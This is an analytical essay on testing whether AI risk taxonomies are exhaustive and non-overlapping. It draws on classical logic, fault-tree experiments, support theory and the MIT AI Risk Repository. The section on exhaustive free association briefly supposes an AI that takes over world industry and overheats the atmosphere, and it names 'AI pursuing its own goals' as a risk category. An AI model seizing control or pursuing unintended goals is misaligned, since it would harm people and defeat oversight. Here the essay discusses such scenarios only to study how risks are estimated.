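# Testing whether AI risk taxonomies are exhaustive and non-overlapping

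## What makes a classification complete and free of overlap

A taxonomy is a set of defined categories, often arranged in levels, for sorting the members of a stated domain. Researchers, companies and governments have published dozens of taxonomies of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and some of its possible futures. Officials attach legal duties to the categories, auditors use them to choose what to test, and forecasters assign each one a probability and add these up. They all assume that the taxonomy leaves out nothing that matters and counts nothing twice.

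Logicians were concerned with both requirements long before AI existed. Plato tried to define the sophist by repeatedly splitting a broad class in two, and "division" remained a standard chapter in logic textbooks until about 1920. Most of the vocabulary comes from that tradition.

### Terms

Frické's encyclopedia article *Logical division* uses the example of a jeweller sorting the rings in a shop. The rings for sale are the domain, meaning all the things the categories are supposed to sort. The unit of classification is the kind of thing that goes into a category, here a single ring rather than a gemstone or a customer's order. The jeweller picks a basis of division, which is the one question used to split the rings into categories. If the question is which stone a ring carries, the categories are diamond, sapphire and so on.

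Those categories are exhaustive if every ring falls into at least one of them. A plain gold band falls into none, so they are not exhaustive. They are mutually exclusive if no ring falls into more than one, and a ring with a diamond and a sapphire falls into two. A set of categories with both properties is a partition, such as "under $500" and "$500 or more". A residual category, such as "other", holds whatever the named categories leave out, including the gold band. Price and gemstone are two facets, which are independent bases of division that the jeweller applies to the same ring, so each ring gets one value for price and one for stone.

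The unit of classification has caused trouble for AI risk taxonomies. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) tried to merge published frameworks into a single scheme but could not. Some frameworks sorted causes, such as humans creating dangerous AI by mistake, while others sorted hazards and harms, such as noisy training data, and the two kinds did not map onto each other. The team built two taxonomies instead. The unit also determines whether the categories' shares should add up to 100%. The shares of *risks* in their seven domains divide a whole, so they add up to 99% after rounding. The shares of *documents* that discuss each domain add up to 455% because a document can discuss several.

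### One basis at a time

The classical rule is that each step of division uses one basis. Frické takes it from a 1918 textbook, which also requires that the classes exclude one another, that together they match the class being divided, and that division go in the smallest available steps. Using one basis mostly serves to keep the classes exclusive. Dividing men into Americans, Frenchmen, Germans, mechanics and artists mixes nationality with occupation. The classes might happen not to overlap, but a French artist would belong to two of them. Frické also cites a real British library scheme that divided learners into teenager, adult, older person, parent and housewife.

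AI risk lists break the rule in the same way. On the eve of the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. The story drew on tests of seven AI products arranged by a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, skip a required step or go on the wrong day (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

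Suppose one of those answers gives a voter the wrong polling date, and the voter believes it and misses the election. This event fits three categories in Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy. It fits false or misleading information, which includes systems that "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information". It fits lack of capability or robustness, which covers systems that fail to perform reliably. It also fits overreliance and unsafe use, since the voter trusted the chatbot on something that was easy to check elsewhere. All three classifications follow the definitions. Misinformation is a kind of output, lack of robustness is a fault in the system, and overreliance is something a user does, so one event can easily involve all three.

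A coder can pick whichever category fits best. To decide, Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as the original document presented it, which works when the unit is a risk as some author described it. When the unit is an event, this rule leaves the choice of category to whoever wrote the report, and a second reporter may well emphasize a different aspect of the same event.

Stock, in the 1888 textbook *Deductive Logic*, thought there was no better test for a mixed basis than to look for individuals that fall into two classes. Finding one shows that the classification mixes bases, but a classification can also mix bases without any overlap. Stock's example is the division of triangles into scalene, isosceles and equiangular. The first two terms concern sides and the third concerns angles, yet no triangle falls into two classes (if "isosceles" means exactly two equal sides), because a triangle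 with three equal angles always has three equal sides.

Stock also held that a single basis guarantees exclusivity, which seems too strong. It does so only if every item has exactly one answer to the question, and the ring with two stones has two. "Did a human or an AI cause the harm?" is also a single question, but for the misled voter the answer is probably both. Frické more or less concedes the point by defining one basis as "any simple basis that guarantees exclusivity", which makes the rule true by definition and therefore no longer a separate test.

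An author who needs several bases can use them one after another or side by side. Hjørland (2017), in *Classification*, quotes terms that the methodologist Alberto Marradi proposed in 1990. One basis gives a classification scheme, several in succession give a taxonomy, and several considered jointly give a typology. In such a taxonomy, splitting by property X and then by Y gives a different tree from splitting by Y and then by X. Hjørland notes that many authors use the words differently. By Marradi's definitions, many AI "taxonomies" would need another name.

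In 1994, the sociologist Kenneth Bailey gave an example of a typology that crosses intelligence with motivation. It classes people as intelligent or unintelligent and as motivated or unmotivated, and gives the four combinations names such as "underachiever". Because each dimension is a pair of opposites, the four cells form a partition, at least if intelligence is treated as having only two levels.

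Facets generalize this. *Facet analysis*, from the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), reproduces a 1960 passage in which the librarian B. C. Vickery asked that each facet come from a single characteristic of division. A record of the polling-date event with three facets would list a false statement under output, unreliability under system fault and failure to check under user behaviour, so the event would be entered once with three values. Each facet also needs a value for "none" or "unknown" to be exhaustive. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, does something similar on a larger scale. Its *List of taxonomies* includes separate schemes for the harm, the technical failure and the risk domain.

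The bases of a flat list are often unstated, so readers have to infer them from the types. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld called this exercise substruction, and *Typology* (Hjørland, 2006) relays Marradi's account of it. Recovering output, system and user from the three chatbot categories was a small example.

### Three senses of "complete"

Completeness *by logic* means that the categories cover every possibility, known or unknown. The surest way to get it is to name one class and make the other its negation. Every building is either brick or non-brick, and we know this without inspecting any. As Stock insisted, a longer list is also complete by logic if its last class stays negative, as in brick, wood, stone and "none of these". If someone replaces "none of these" with "concrete", the claim that the list is complete rests on experience, and a house built of straw bales refutes it.

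A coherent possibility that fits no category refutes the claim that a classification is logically complete, even if that possibility has never occurred. Dividing cases into X and not-X leaves no such gap, but most of the interesting cases may end up in not-X. The logician Jevons thought it absurd to divide the counties of England into Middlesex and not-Middlesex.

Completeness *by evidence* means that the categories cover every known case. Frické's example divides vertebrates into mammals, birds, reptiles and fish. Logic alone can't determine whether that list is exhaustive, but the existence of frogs shows that it isn't. One actual case that fits no category refutes a claim of completeness, while cases that do fit can only support it. Statisticians can quantify that support. If 300 randomly drawn cases all fit, the share of cases that don't is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This is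 reassuring about common events, but there are no cases to sample for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

Completeness *relative to another list* means that every item on some outside list fits into a category. An item that fits nowhere disproves completeness, unless the item lies outside the taxonomy's domain or the outside list is itself wrong. The taxonomy's coverage is the share of items that fit. This kind of completeness is the easiest to measure but also the weakest, because two lists compiled by people who read the same papers can cover each other perfectly and still miss the same risks. Existing AI frameworks fall short even of this standard. None of the documents that Slattery and colleagues collected discusses all 24 risk subdomains in the combined scheme.

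These senses are easy to confuse. An author might check a taxonomy against someone else's list, find that everything fits, and call the taxonomy "comprehensive", which most readers will take to mean something closer to the first sense.

### What overlaps and gaps do to a total

For two categories A and B, the probability that at least one of them occurs is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The formula subtracts the probability that an outcome falls in both categories because the sum counts such outcomes twice. If the categories are mutually exclusive, that probability is zero and plain addition works. If they are also exhaustive, their probabilities add up to 1. People sometimes confuse mutually exclusive events with independent ones. Two independent events with probabilities of 30% and 20% both occur 6% of the time, so the chance of at least one is 44%, not 50%.

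With three categories, the formula subtracts each pairwise overlap and adds back the part that all three share:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

The polling-date event belongs to all three categories. The first three terms add it three times, the next three subtract it three times, and the last adds it back once, so it is counted once.

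The chatbot tests show how overlapping categories can inflate a total. Gardner reports that, across all questions, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error, and 10.9% had a clear error or a misleading claim. The second category contains the first, so the share of answers with either defect is 10.9%. Adding the two figures would count the answers with clear errors twice and give 16.0%, which is nearly 50% too high. The share with a misleading claim can't be calculated without knowing how many answers had both defects. It could be anywhere from 5.8%, if none did, to 10.9%, if every answer with a clear error also had a misleading claim.

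The Spanish-language questions in the same tests show how a gap can arise. Of the answers about voting, 32% were a refusal, an error or no answer at all, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. At that rate, 100 such questions in Spanish would get 68 substantive answers. If 10 of those were false (an invented number), anyone using a taxonomy whose only category is "false information" would count 10 failures. Adding a category for "no usable answer" would bring the total to 42. Whether a refusal is a failure is debatable, since it may be the safest thing a chatbot can do when it has no reliable source, but without the second category the 32 cases go unrecorded and the question doesn't come up.

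Overlaps are easier to find than gaps, because checking the entries can reveal duplicates but not what the list has no place for. The two errors can also cancel out in a total, so a plausible total is weak evidence that the categories are sound.

### Knowing when to stop

People building a taxonomy usually go back and forth between cases and categories, and at some point must decide whether it is finished. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, proposed criteria for making that decision. They had surveyed 73 papers with new taxonomies and judged that 24 relied largely on intuition.

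Their definition formalizes facets. A taxonomy is a set of *n* dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, such that every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. Each dimension is therefore a partition. The developer first uses the taxonomy's purpose to choose a "meta-characteristic", the general feature from which all the others should follow. Sorting computers for buyers who want processing power will require different dimensions from sorting them by how people use them. The developer then works in rounds, each starting from either a batch of cases or a concept. In their demonstration on mobile applications, the first round examined voice calls, messaging and mobile TV, and produced two dimensions: synchronous or asynchronous, and informational or interactive. They classified mobile TV as synchronous and informational. They had to continue because the round had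 added dimensions and there were more applications to examine.

Besides the definition itself, they list eight objective conditions for ending, from which a developer may choose:

- the developer has examined all the objects, or a representative sample;
- the last round merged or split no objects;
- every characteristic has at least one object under it;
- the last round added no dimension or characteristic;
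- the last round merged or split no dimension or characteristic;
- no dimension repeats another;
- no characteristic repeats another in the same dimension;
- no cell, meaning a combination of characteristics, repeats another.

They add five subjective conditions. A taxonomy should be concise (they suggest seven dimensions, give or take two), robust enough to tell the objects apart, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. They acknowledge that conciseness and robustness can conflict. "Comprehensive" here mostly means completeness by evidence, which is tested by checking whether all objects in the domain, or a random sample of them, can be classified.

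The method suits existing things better than it suits dangers. The third condition requires the developer to find an object for an empty characteristic or else delete it. Applied literally to AI risks, this would remove every kind of catastrophe that has not happened yet, unless written scenarios count as objects. A last round that adds nothing new is also only as informative as the cases examined. Nickerson and colleagues aim for useful taxonomies, not "best" or "correct" ones. The only sufficient condition they offer for usefulness is that other people use the taxonomy, which they admit is tautological. Eight years later, *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers were still applying the method without much consistency or transparency.

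### Classification for a purpose

Some theorists deny that a classification has to be a partition. Hjørland argues that only particular theories of classification require a single basis, exclusivity and exhaustiveness. The best-known rival theory comes from Wittgenstein, who could find no feature that all games share, and from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who considered a blackbird a better example of a bird than a penguin. If membership comes in degrees, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether an event belongs to a category, and a count of overlaps then depends on the threshold chosen for membership.

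Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, quoted by Nickerson and colleagues, define a classification system as a set of boxes into which things are put to "do some kind of work". In an ideal system, the boxes cover everything and do not overlap, but working systems often depart from this ideal. A library may follow a published scheme and still keep its best-sellers on a separate shelf. Frické points out that the Dewey Decimal system files the works of Keats under English literature in general and not in any of its subclasses, so the subclasses are not exhaustive.

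Hjørland (2025), in *The Purposefulness of Classification*, describes asking a class of master's students how one might classify the people in the room. They suggested nationality, age, blood type and preferred food, among other things, until one objected that it depended on what the classification was for, which was the answer Hjørland wanted. The article borrows a similar example from the philosopher John Dewey, in which woodworkers, orchardists and artists group cherry trees differently and may all be right.

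Some classifications are still better than others. Dewey thought there was an objective standard, because one grouping helps the cabinetmaker and another hinders him. Hjørland is replying to Gnoli (2025), in *Is an all-purpose classification possible?*, which questions the doctrine that every classification merely reflects some perspective and that none is superior to the rest.

That dispute is largely about natural kinds, such as species and chemical elements. AI risks are hardly natural kinds and are closer to what Frické calls artificial classes, which people devise for a particular purpose, like income bands for taxpayers. Frické, who favors logical division, thinks it works best for artificial classes. So it is probably possible to partition AI risks, but whether it is worth the effort depends on the purpose. If a team is working through a checklist before releasing a chatbot, listing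 the risk that it gives a wrong polling date under three headings does no harm and may make the problem harder to miss. But a forecaster who adds up the risks under those headings has to know how much they overlap to avoid double counting.

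## How missing or split categories change estimates: the fault-tree experiments

A forecaster who suspects that a list of risks has gaps can compensate by giving the residual category, "other", a bigger share. That works only if people can tell how much a list leaves out. In the 1970s, three psychologists in Oregon tested whether people can do this, using the familiar problem of a car that won't start.

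### The car experiment

Engineers draw fault trees to work out how a system might fail. The failure goes at the top, the main kinds of cause branch out below it, and more specific causes branch out below those. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reproduces a tree for radioactive waste escaping from a salt mine. Groundwater might carry the waste out, for instance after someone drills into the mine by accident, or a meteorite, a nuclear weapon or a volcano might release it directly. Analysts put a probability on each branch and combine them, so a branch that nobody thought of adds nothing to the total. The DC-10 airliner's designers made such an omission when they did not realize that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls, and the plane failed on several early flights as a result.

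In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein varied three features of a fault tree for the car: which branches it included, how much detail it gave, and whether a branch was shown whole or split. Extra detail changed people's estimates only slightly. People judged a branch more important when it was split in two. Removing branches had the most striking effect.

Participants read that a car sometimes fails to start and delays a trip by at least a minute. For every 100 such delays, they estimated how many came from each branch of the tree, and their answers had to add up to 100. The full tree had six named branches, each listing specific causes (the battery branch included lights left on, old age and cold weather), and a final branch for "all other problems". The instructions included a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

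One group of college students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups each saw a tree with three of the six named branches missing. The researchers later repeated the comparison with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. These are the mean answers, as percentages of all starting failures, with the number of people in each group:

| Branch | Students, full tree (93) | Students, first short tree (29) | Students, second short tree (26) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, first short tree (16) |
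|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 | 24.8 | – |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |

The first short tree omits starting, ignition and mischief problems, so they belong under "all other problems". If the groups had similar beliefs about cars, that branch should have received 7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 = 46.8%, but it received 14.0%. On the second short tree, it should have received 61.1% but received 22.7%. For the mechanics, it should have received 44.1% but received 21.5%.

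If the students given the first short tree had entirely forgotten the missing branches and scaled up the rest to total 100%, they would have given "other" 7.8 / 61.1 = 12.8%, close to the actual 14.0%. They would have given the battery 43.2%, which is exactly what they did give. So this group answered almost as if they had forgotten the starter and ignition, which their tree left out.

The others did a little better. Complete neglect would have produced 16.7% for "other" among the students with the second short tree, and 9.7% among the mechanics. On a scale where 0% is complete neglect and 100% is full consistency, the two student groups reached about 4% and 14%, and the mechanics, despite 15 years of repairing cars, reached only about 34%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a bit harsh, although the comparison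 is rough, with groups of only 13 and 16 mechanics.

In a second study, the researchers got the same results and also found that people who saw a short tree thought cars were less likely to fail to start in the first place. Leaving out branches therefore lowered the estimated total risk as well as distorting the share assigned to different causes, which is worse for anyone who adds up risks.

### Why people overlook what is missing

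Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations.

One explanation is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A tree without an ignition branch doesn't remind people of ignition trouble.

Another possible explanation is ambiguity caused by overlapping categories. If a tree has no ignition branch, someone might reasonably put a faulty spark plug under "other engine problems". The "other" share would then be too small because people had moved causes to different branches, not because they had forgotten them. The 1978 figures show only faint signs of this. On the students' first short tree, the engine branch got 11.6%, slightly less than the 12.4% expected from simple rescaling. The mechanics' fuel share rose to 22.9%, more than the 15.6% expected from rescaling, but the groups were so small that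 this could easily be noise.

The remaining explanation, credibility, makes the participants' estimates look the most reasonable. They may have assumed that whoever drew a professional-looking tree had included the main causes. If so, it made sense to assign a small share to "other."

To separate the three explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was and watched people come up with causes and sort them into branches. Availability was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and ambiguity added to the problem wherever the designer of a tree could not remove it. Participants had clear ideas about what makes a fault tree credible, but Russo and Kolzow could trace none of the underestimation to credibility. So when people give a low estimate for "other" in a published risk list, they don't seem to be reasoning about how carefully someone compiled the list, which would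 be the most charitable explanation.

People also overestimate how complete a list is when they write it themselves. A master's thesis by Martin (1989), *Risk perception and precautionary intent for common consumer products*, describes experiments from the 1980s in which Brems asked people to think of ways household products cause accidents. They believed they had covered 80% of the possible scenarios but had covered only 40%. Brems measured this against a list pooled from earlier participants, which must have had gaps of its own, so the real figure was probably lower. When people saw what they had missed, they more often said they had failed to recall it than that they had never known of it. This fits the availability explanation and suggests that prompts could fill many of a list's gaps, though only those somebody already knows about.

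Brems then had people estimate how many injuries each product caused, before and after building fault trees for the products. The correlation between their estimates and injury statistics was 0.70 before the exercise and 0.64 after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Their confidence rose even though their accuracy did not improve. In a further experiment by Martin, people who wrote or received accident scenarios did no better than people who did not, and sometimes did worse. Perhaps people estimate frequency from a general impression that a list of scenarios doesn't improve.

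### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler turned findings like these into a general theory. In *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, written *s*, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

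P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The other assumption concerns "unpacking", which means replacing a general description with a list of its parts. If A covers the same ground as A₁ and A₂ together, and those two don't overlap, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the parts therefore tends to add support, because it brings to mind evidence that the general description did not.

Suppose a car can have only three faults, and a driver's support is 3 for the battery, 2 for the fuel system and 1 for the ignition. If the driver considers all three by name, the battery gets a probability of 3 / (3 + 2 + 1) = 50%. If the driver is instead asked whether the fault is the battery or "something else", the support for "something else" might be 2 rather than 2 + 1 = 3, because the phrase brings less to mind than "fuel or ignition" would. The battery then gets 3 / (3 + 2) = 60%.

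The same thing happens if the driver judges the other faults one at a time. If "something other than fuel" has a support of 3 instead of 4, the fuel system gets 2 / 5 = 40%. If "something other than the ignition" has 4 instead of 5, the ignition gets 1 / 5 = 20%. The three answers add up to 120%, although exactly one of the faults must be present. Each answer looks fine by itself, since 60% for the battery leaves 40% for everything else. Tversky and Koehler found the same pattern in their experiments, where judgments of two alternatives added up to 100%, but with more than two the parts added up to more than the whole.

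A total above 100% doesn't prove that categories overlap, because asking about mutually exclusive categories separately can also produce one. A forecaster who collects a separate probability for each type of AI risk, with only a vague "no such event" as the alternative, could get an inflated total even if the taxonomy is exhaustive and non-overlapping.

Tversky and Koehler tested whether estimates rise only because people take a named category as a hint that it is common. They asked people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples who have exactly that many children. A phone number can't be a hint about family size, yet the estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger for probabilities than for frequencies. The students in the car experiment estimated frequencies (the number of delays out of every 100),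 which makes their neglect of the missing branches a little more striking.

### Splitting a category in two

An exhaustive taxonomy can still shift estimates, because its author has to decide how finely to divide each part. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) studied a standard procedure in which an analyst lists exclusive and exhaustive events and an expert assigns a probability to each. The experts' answers leaned toward equal probabilities across the listed events, which Fox and Clemen call partition dependence. They think people start from an "ignorance prior", in which every listed event is equally likely, and then don't adjust it far enough to match what they know.

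A simple formula describes this. If there are *n* categories, and *w* is the weight that a person unwittingly gives to the even split, then

answer = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × own judgment

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a study that tries to reduce partition dependence, uses a model of this type.

People also divide money this way. For example, a funder might have $600,000 for research on three kinds of AI risk: misuse, accidents and job losses. The funder thinks misuse and accidents each deserve 40% and job losses 20%, but gives half the weight to an even split (again, an invented figure). An even split across three budget lines is $200,000 each, so each risk gets the midpoint between $200,000 and the amount the funder thinks it deserves. Misuse, for example, gets $220,000 instead of $240,000.

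Then a colleague replaces "misuse" with two lines, "cyberattacks" and "biological weapons". There are now four lines, so an even split is $150,000 each. The funder thinks that each half of misuse deserves $120,000 and gives it $135,000. Misuse as a whole rises from $220,000 to $270,000, and accidents and job losses lose $25,000 each. If the colleague had split job losses instead, the result would have been different again:

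| | Considered amount | Three lines | Misuse split | Job losses split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | $240,000 | $220,000 | $270,000 | $195,000 |
| Accidents | $240,000 | $220,000 | $195,000 | $195,000 |
| Job losses | $120,000 | $160,000 | $135,000 | $210,000 |

In the last column, job losses get more money than either of the other two kinds of risk, although the funder thinks they deserve half as much. This happens even though nobody has learned anything new about AI and every set of budget lines covers the same three kinds of risk without gaps or overlaps. An exhaustive, non-overlapping set of categories can therefore still distort how money is allocated.

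The size and reliability of the effect depend on the people and the task. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found it when people divided money among beneficiaries and when they spread experiences over time. It was weaker in people who had more relevant experience or stronger preferences. Zax, Bass and colleagues re-examined one of the 2005 set-ups, in which people choose candy from several bowls, and found no clear effect in three experiments with 300 participants, though they don't dispute that the phenomenon exists.

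Grouping can affect choices even when people pick only one option and have nothing to divide among the groups. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein let people choose one of six charities, three for animals and three for the environment, to receive a $10 donation. Some of the donations were actually paid. When the menu listed the animal charities separately and grouped the environmental ones on a single line, 85% of people chose an animal charity. When the grouping was reversed, 53% did. All six names were visible on both menus.

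Even division can't explain how a person picks a single charity, so Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for another cause. Their evidence suggests that people take the layout of the options as a sign of what others usually choose. This seems to conflict with Russo and Kolzow, who found no effect of credibility, but the tasks are different. Someone choosing a charity may care what is popular, but popularity doesn't help anyone estimate how often a car battery dies. A grantmaker who reads a taxonomy to decide what to fund is arguably both choosing and estimating.

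### Exhaustive free association

People also use lists to argue that something can't happen. In an October 2025 blog post, *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts*, J Bostock calls one faulty form of this argument "exhaustive free association". Someone thinks of a few possibilities, rejects each one, can't think of any more and concludes that nothing is left. The reasoning would be valid if the list were complete, but brainstorming gives no reason to think it is.

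Bostock accepts that lists can be useful. Mathematicians sometimes prove that a problem comes down to exactly 523 cases and then check all 523, and the hard part is proving that no other cases exist. Someone who has been to plenty of parties can list what to buy for one fairly successfully. But an argument about something unprecedented can look just like these examples, and anyone who objects has to defend the awkward claim that there is probably an answer nobody has thought of yet.

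In one example, by Bostock's account, a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) listed the main ways an AI could kill everyone, such as a pandemic, nuclear war or chemical weapons. They judged each unlikely to kill everyone, and so gave a probability of AI killing everyone that Bostock recalls as less than 1%. Their list did not include, for example, an AI that takes over the world's industry and heats the atmosphere to 150 °C as a by-product.

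The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. According to its 2023 report, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

Bostock's description of their reasoning is less well supported. A participant in the tournament replied under his post that most superforecasters had not listed those methods at all. They had tried to imagine how AI could differ enough from ordinary technology to attempt something like starting a nuclear war, and mostly couldn't, so they never considered specific ways of killing people. The participant thought "Proof by Failure of Imagination" was a better name for this. This is one person's recollection of a large group, but that person was there, and Bostock offers no evidence for his version. If the participant is right, adding overheated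 atmospheres to the list would have changed few forecasts, because the low number came from an earlier judgment about what AI could become. A low number also doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was bad, though Bostock more or less assumes it does.

Another reader of the post suggested classifying by human necessities instead of by kinds of disaster that have already killed many people, such as pandemics, wars and chemical weapons. One would list the conditions humans need to live, such as breathable air, farmland and a moderate temperature, and ask whether an AI could take each one away. This list is easier to complete, since physiologists know roughly what keeps people alive, and the overheated atmosphere has an obvious place on it. The suggestion is useful whichever version is true, although the list doesn't show how likely any of these losses is.

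Bostock allows several defences against the accusation. One is to use a reference class, a group of similar past cases, as long as one class is clearly the most suitable. A Honda is obviously a car, but a horse could be classed as a herbivore or a mode of transport, which would lead to different predictions. Another defence is to show in some other way that the list is exhaustive. Bostock's preferred defence is to improve the argument by stating its assumptions, moving up to a general principle, or working down through specific cases.

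This leaves out a modest defence that is often the best one available. A search that finds nothing is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find something. Suppose a forecaster thinks it is 50% likely that some workable route to a catastrophe exists, and believes that a day of brainstorming would find such a route 80% of the time. If the day turns up nothing, the probability falls to

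(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%

If brainstorming really finds the route only 40% of the time, the right answer is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 38%

The 80% and 40% figures come from Brems's work on household accidents, where people believed they had reached 80% but had reached only 40%. These figures may not apply to AI, but the example shows how much depends on a number that people seem bad at judging. In both cases, the forecaster should worry less after a fruitless search, but not stop worrying. A fruitless search is even less reassuring against an intelligent opponent, who will avoid the routes that the defenders have thought of and blocked.

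### From cars to AI risk

Omissions are probably harder to notice in a list of AI risks than in a fault tree for a car, because drivers and mechanics have seen many cars fail to start and nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. The mechanics did better with the short tree than the students did, and Fox and colleagues found that relevant experience weakened partition dependence, so people who judge unprecedented events should be at least as vulnerable as the students were. But strong preferences also weakened partition dependence, and many people who work on AI risk have firm views about which dangers matter. A funder with a settled opinion might hardly react to a split category, while an official new to the subject might follow the layout of the list quite closely.

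The task also differs. The students divided up 100 failures that had already happened, so their mistakes about shares could not change the total. With AI, people usually want to know the total. The most directly applicable result is therefore from the second study, in which people who saw fewer causes thought failure less likely overall. That result should worry anyone who uses such a tree to estimate the chance of an AI disaster. The experiments also give a reason not to be reassured when surveyed experts assign little probability to "other", since the students did so even when "other" should have held nearly half of the cases.

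Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with AI risk categories, though it would be easy to do. The 1978 design only checks whether two groups with similar beliefs give consistent answers, so nobody needs to know the right answer. A researcher could randomly assign forecasters to a full list of AI risks or to one with several categories missing, and see whether the second group adds the missing categories' probability to "other". A third group could get the full list with one category split in two. The short-tree groups in the original study had fewer than 30 people each, and some surveys of AI researchers have had thousands of respondents, so researchers could run the experiment within an already planned survey by giving different respondents different versions of the list.

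## The MIT AI Risk Repository: combining 74 published frameworks

The AI Risk Repository, run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), combines risks from published frameworks. Slattery and colleagues copied the risks into one database, then looked for categories that could hold them all. They know of no earlier attempt to do this rigorously. Brems used much the same idea to test how many household accidents people could think of, comparing their answers with a pool of other people's lists.

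Combining frameworks fills gaps as long as they omit different risks, because a risk that only one of the 74 mentions still enters the combined list.

### Finding the frameworks

In April 2024, the team searched seven preprint servers and Scopus, a large index of academic papers. They looked for English-language documents with a term for AI, a term such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and a term such as "risk" or "harm". To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks and cover more than one industry and place. The team rejected book chapters, theses and commentaries. After registering their plan publicly, they also decided to reject documents about only one category of risk.

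With suggestions from experts, this produced 17,288 records. Two team members screened them with ASReview, a program that uses the reviewers' decisions to rank the remaining records by likely relevance. They looked at 7,945 records, left the other 9,343 unread, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. The database search found fewer than half of these, 21. The team found 13 more by following citations, and experts suggested the other nine.

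The team then copied out each framework's categories and subcategories in the authors' own words, with page numbers. The first release, in August 2024, had 777 risks from 43 frameworks. Experts and readers have suggested more documents since then. The release history in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives these rounded figures, from which the last column follows:

| Release | Frameworks added | Risks added | Risks per framework |
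|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 770 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 300 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 600 | 67 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 200 | 22 |

The peer-reviewed version, which Slattery and colleagues published in March 2026, has 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. (The rounded additions come to rather more than that.)

The repository counts every category and subcategory in each framework as a "risk". "Privacy risks" and "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" are separate entries, although the first contains the second. The repository also counts the same danger again under each new author's name for it. So 1,725 is a count of labels, and the number of distinct ways AI can go wrong could be far smaller, or larger if the frameworks omit many of them.

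### Fitting categories to the pool

The team sorted the labels using "best-fit framework synthesis", a method from medical research. Researchers pick the published framework that seems to suit their purpose best and try to file every item under its categories. They set aside the items that don't fit and look for common themes among them. Then they add, widen, split or merge categories and try again until the items fit.

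Starting from an existing framework is faster than building categories from nothing, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the framework influences how coders interpret the risks. A coder who already has a category called "misinformation" is likely to put a borderline case there without considering whether it needs its own category.

For hazards and harms, the team started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) at Google DeepMind. It was among the most cited and most comprehensive frameworks in the pool, with six areas and 20 subcategories. When one team member tried to sort 100 risks into it, they immediately found that it had no place for AI systems that fail or behave unsafely, such as a system that pursues goals its designers never intended. It also had no place for security weaknesses in AI systems, races between developers,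 or failures of government oversight.

Weidinger and colleagues had set out to classify the risks of language models, so these omissions were hardly a mistake. The repository team added a seventh domain for safety and failures, and new subdomains for the other missing risks. In the 2025 version of the repository, these additions contain about 38% of the risks.

The number of subdomains went from 20 to 24 after the first batch of risks, down to 22 after a second batch of 100, and up to 23 after a third of 577. "Lethal autonomous weapons" had its own subcategory for one round before the team merged it into a broader one for weapons and mass harm. After the third batch, they split "AI pursuing its own goals" in two, to separate how a system behaves from what it is able to do. These decisions were mostly sensible, but the number of subdomains depends partly on the team's taste.

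### Who, why and when

The causal taxonomy asks three questions about each risk: which entity causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The team adapted it from a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy. Each question has two main answers and an "other". The 2026 version gives these shares:

| Question | Main answers | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human 38%, AI 42% | 20% |
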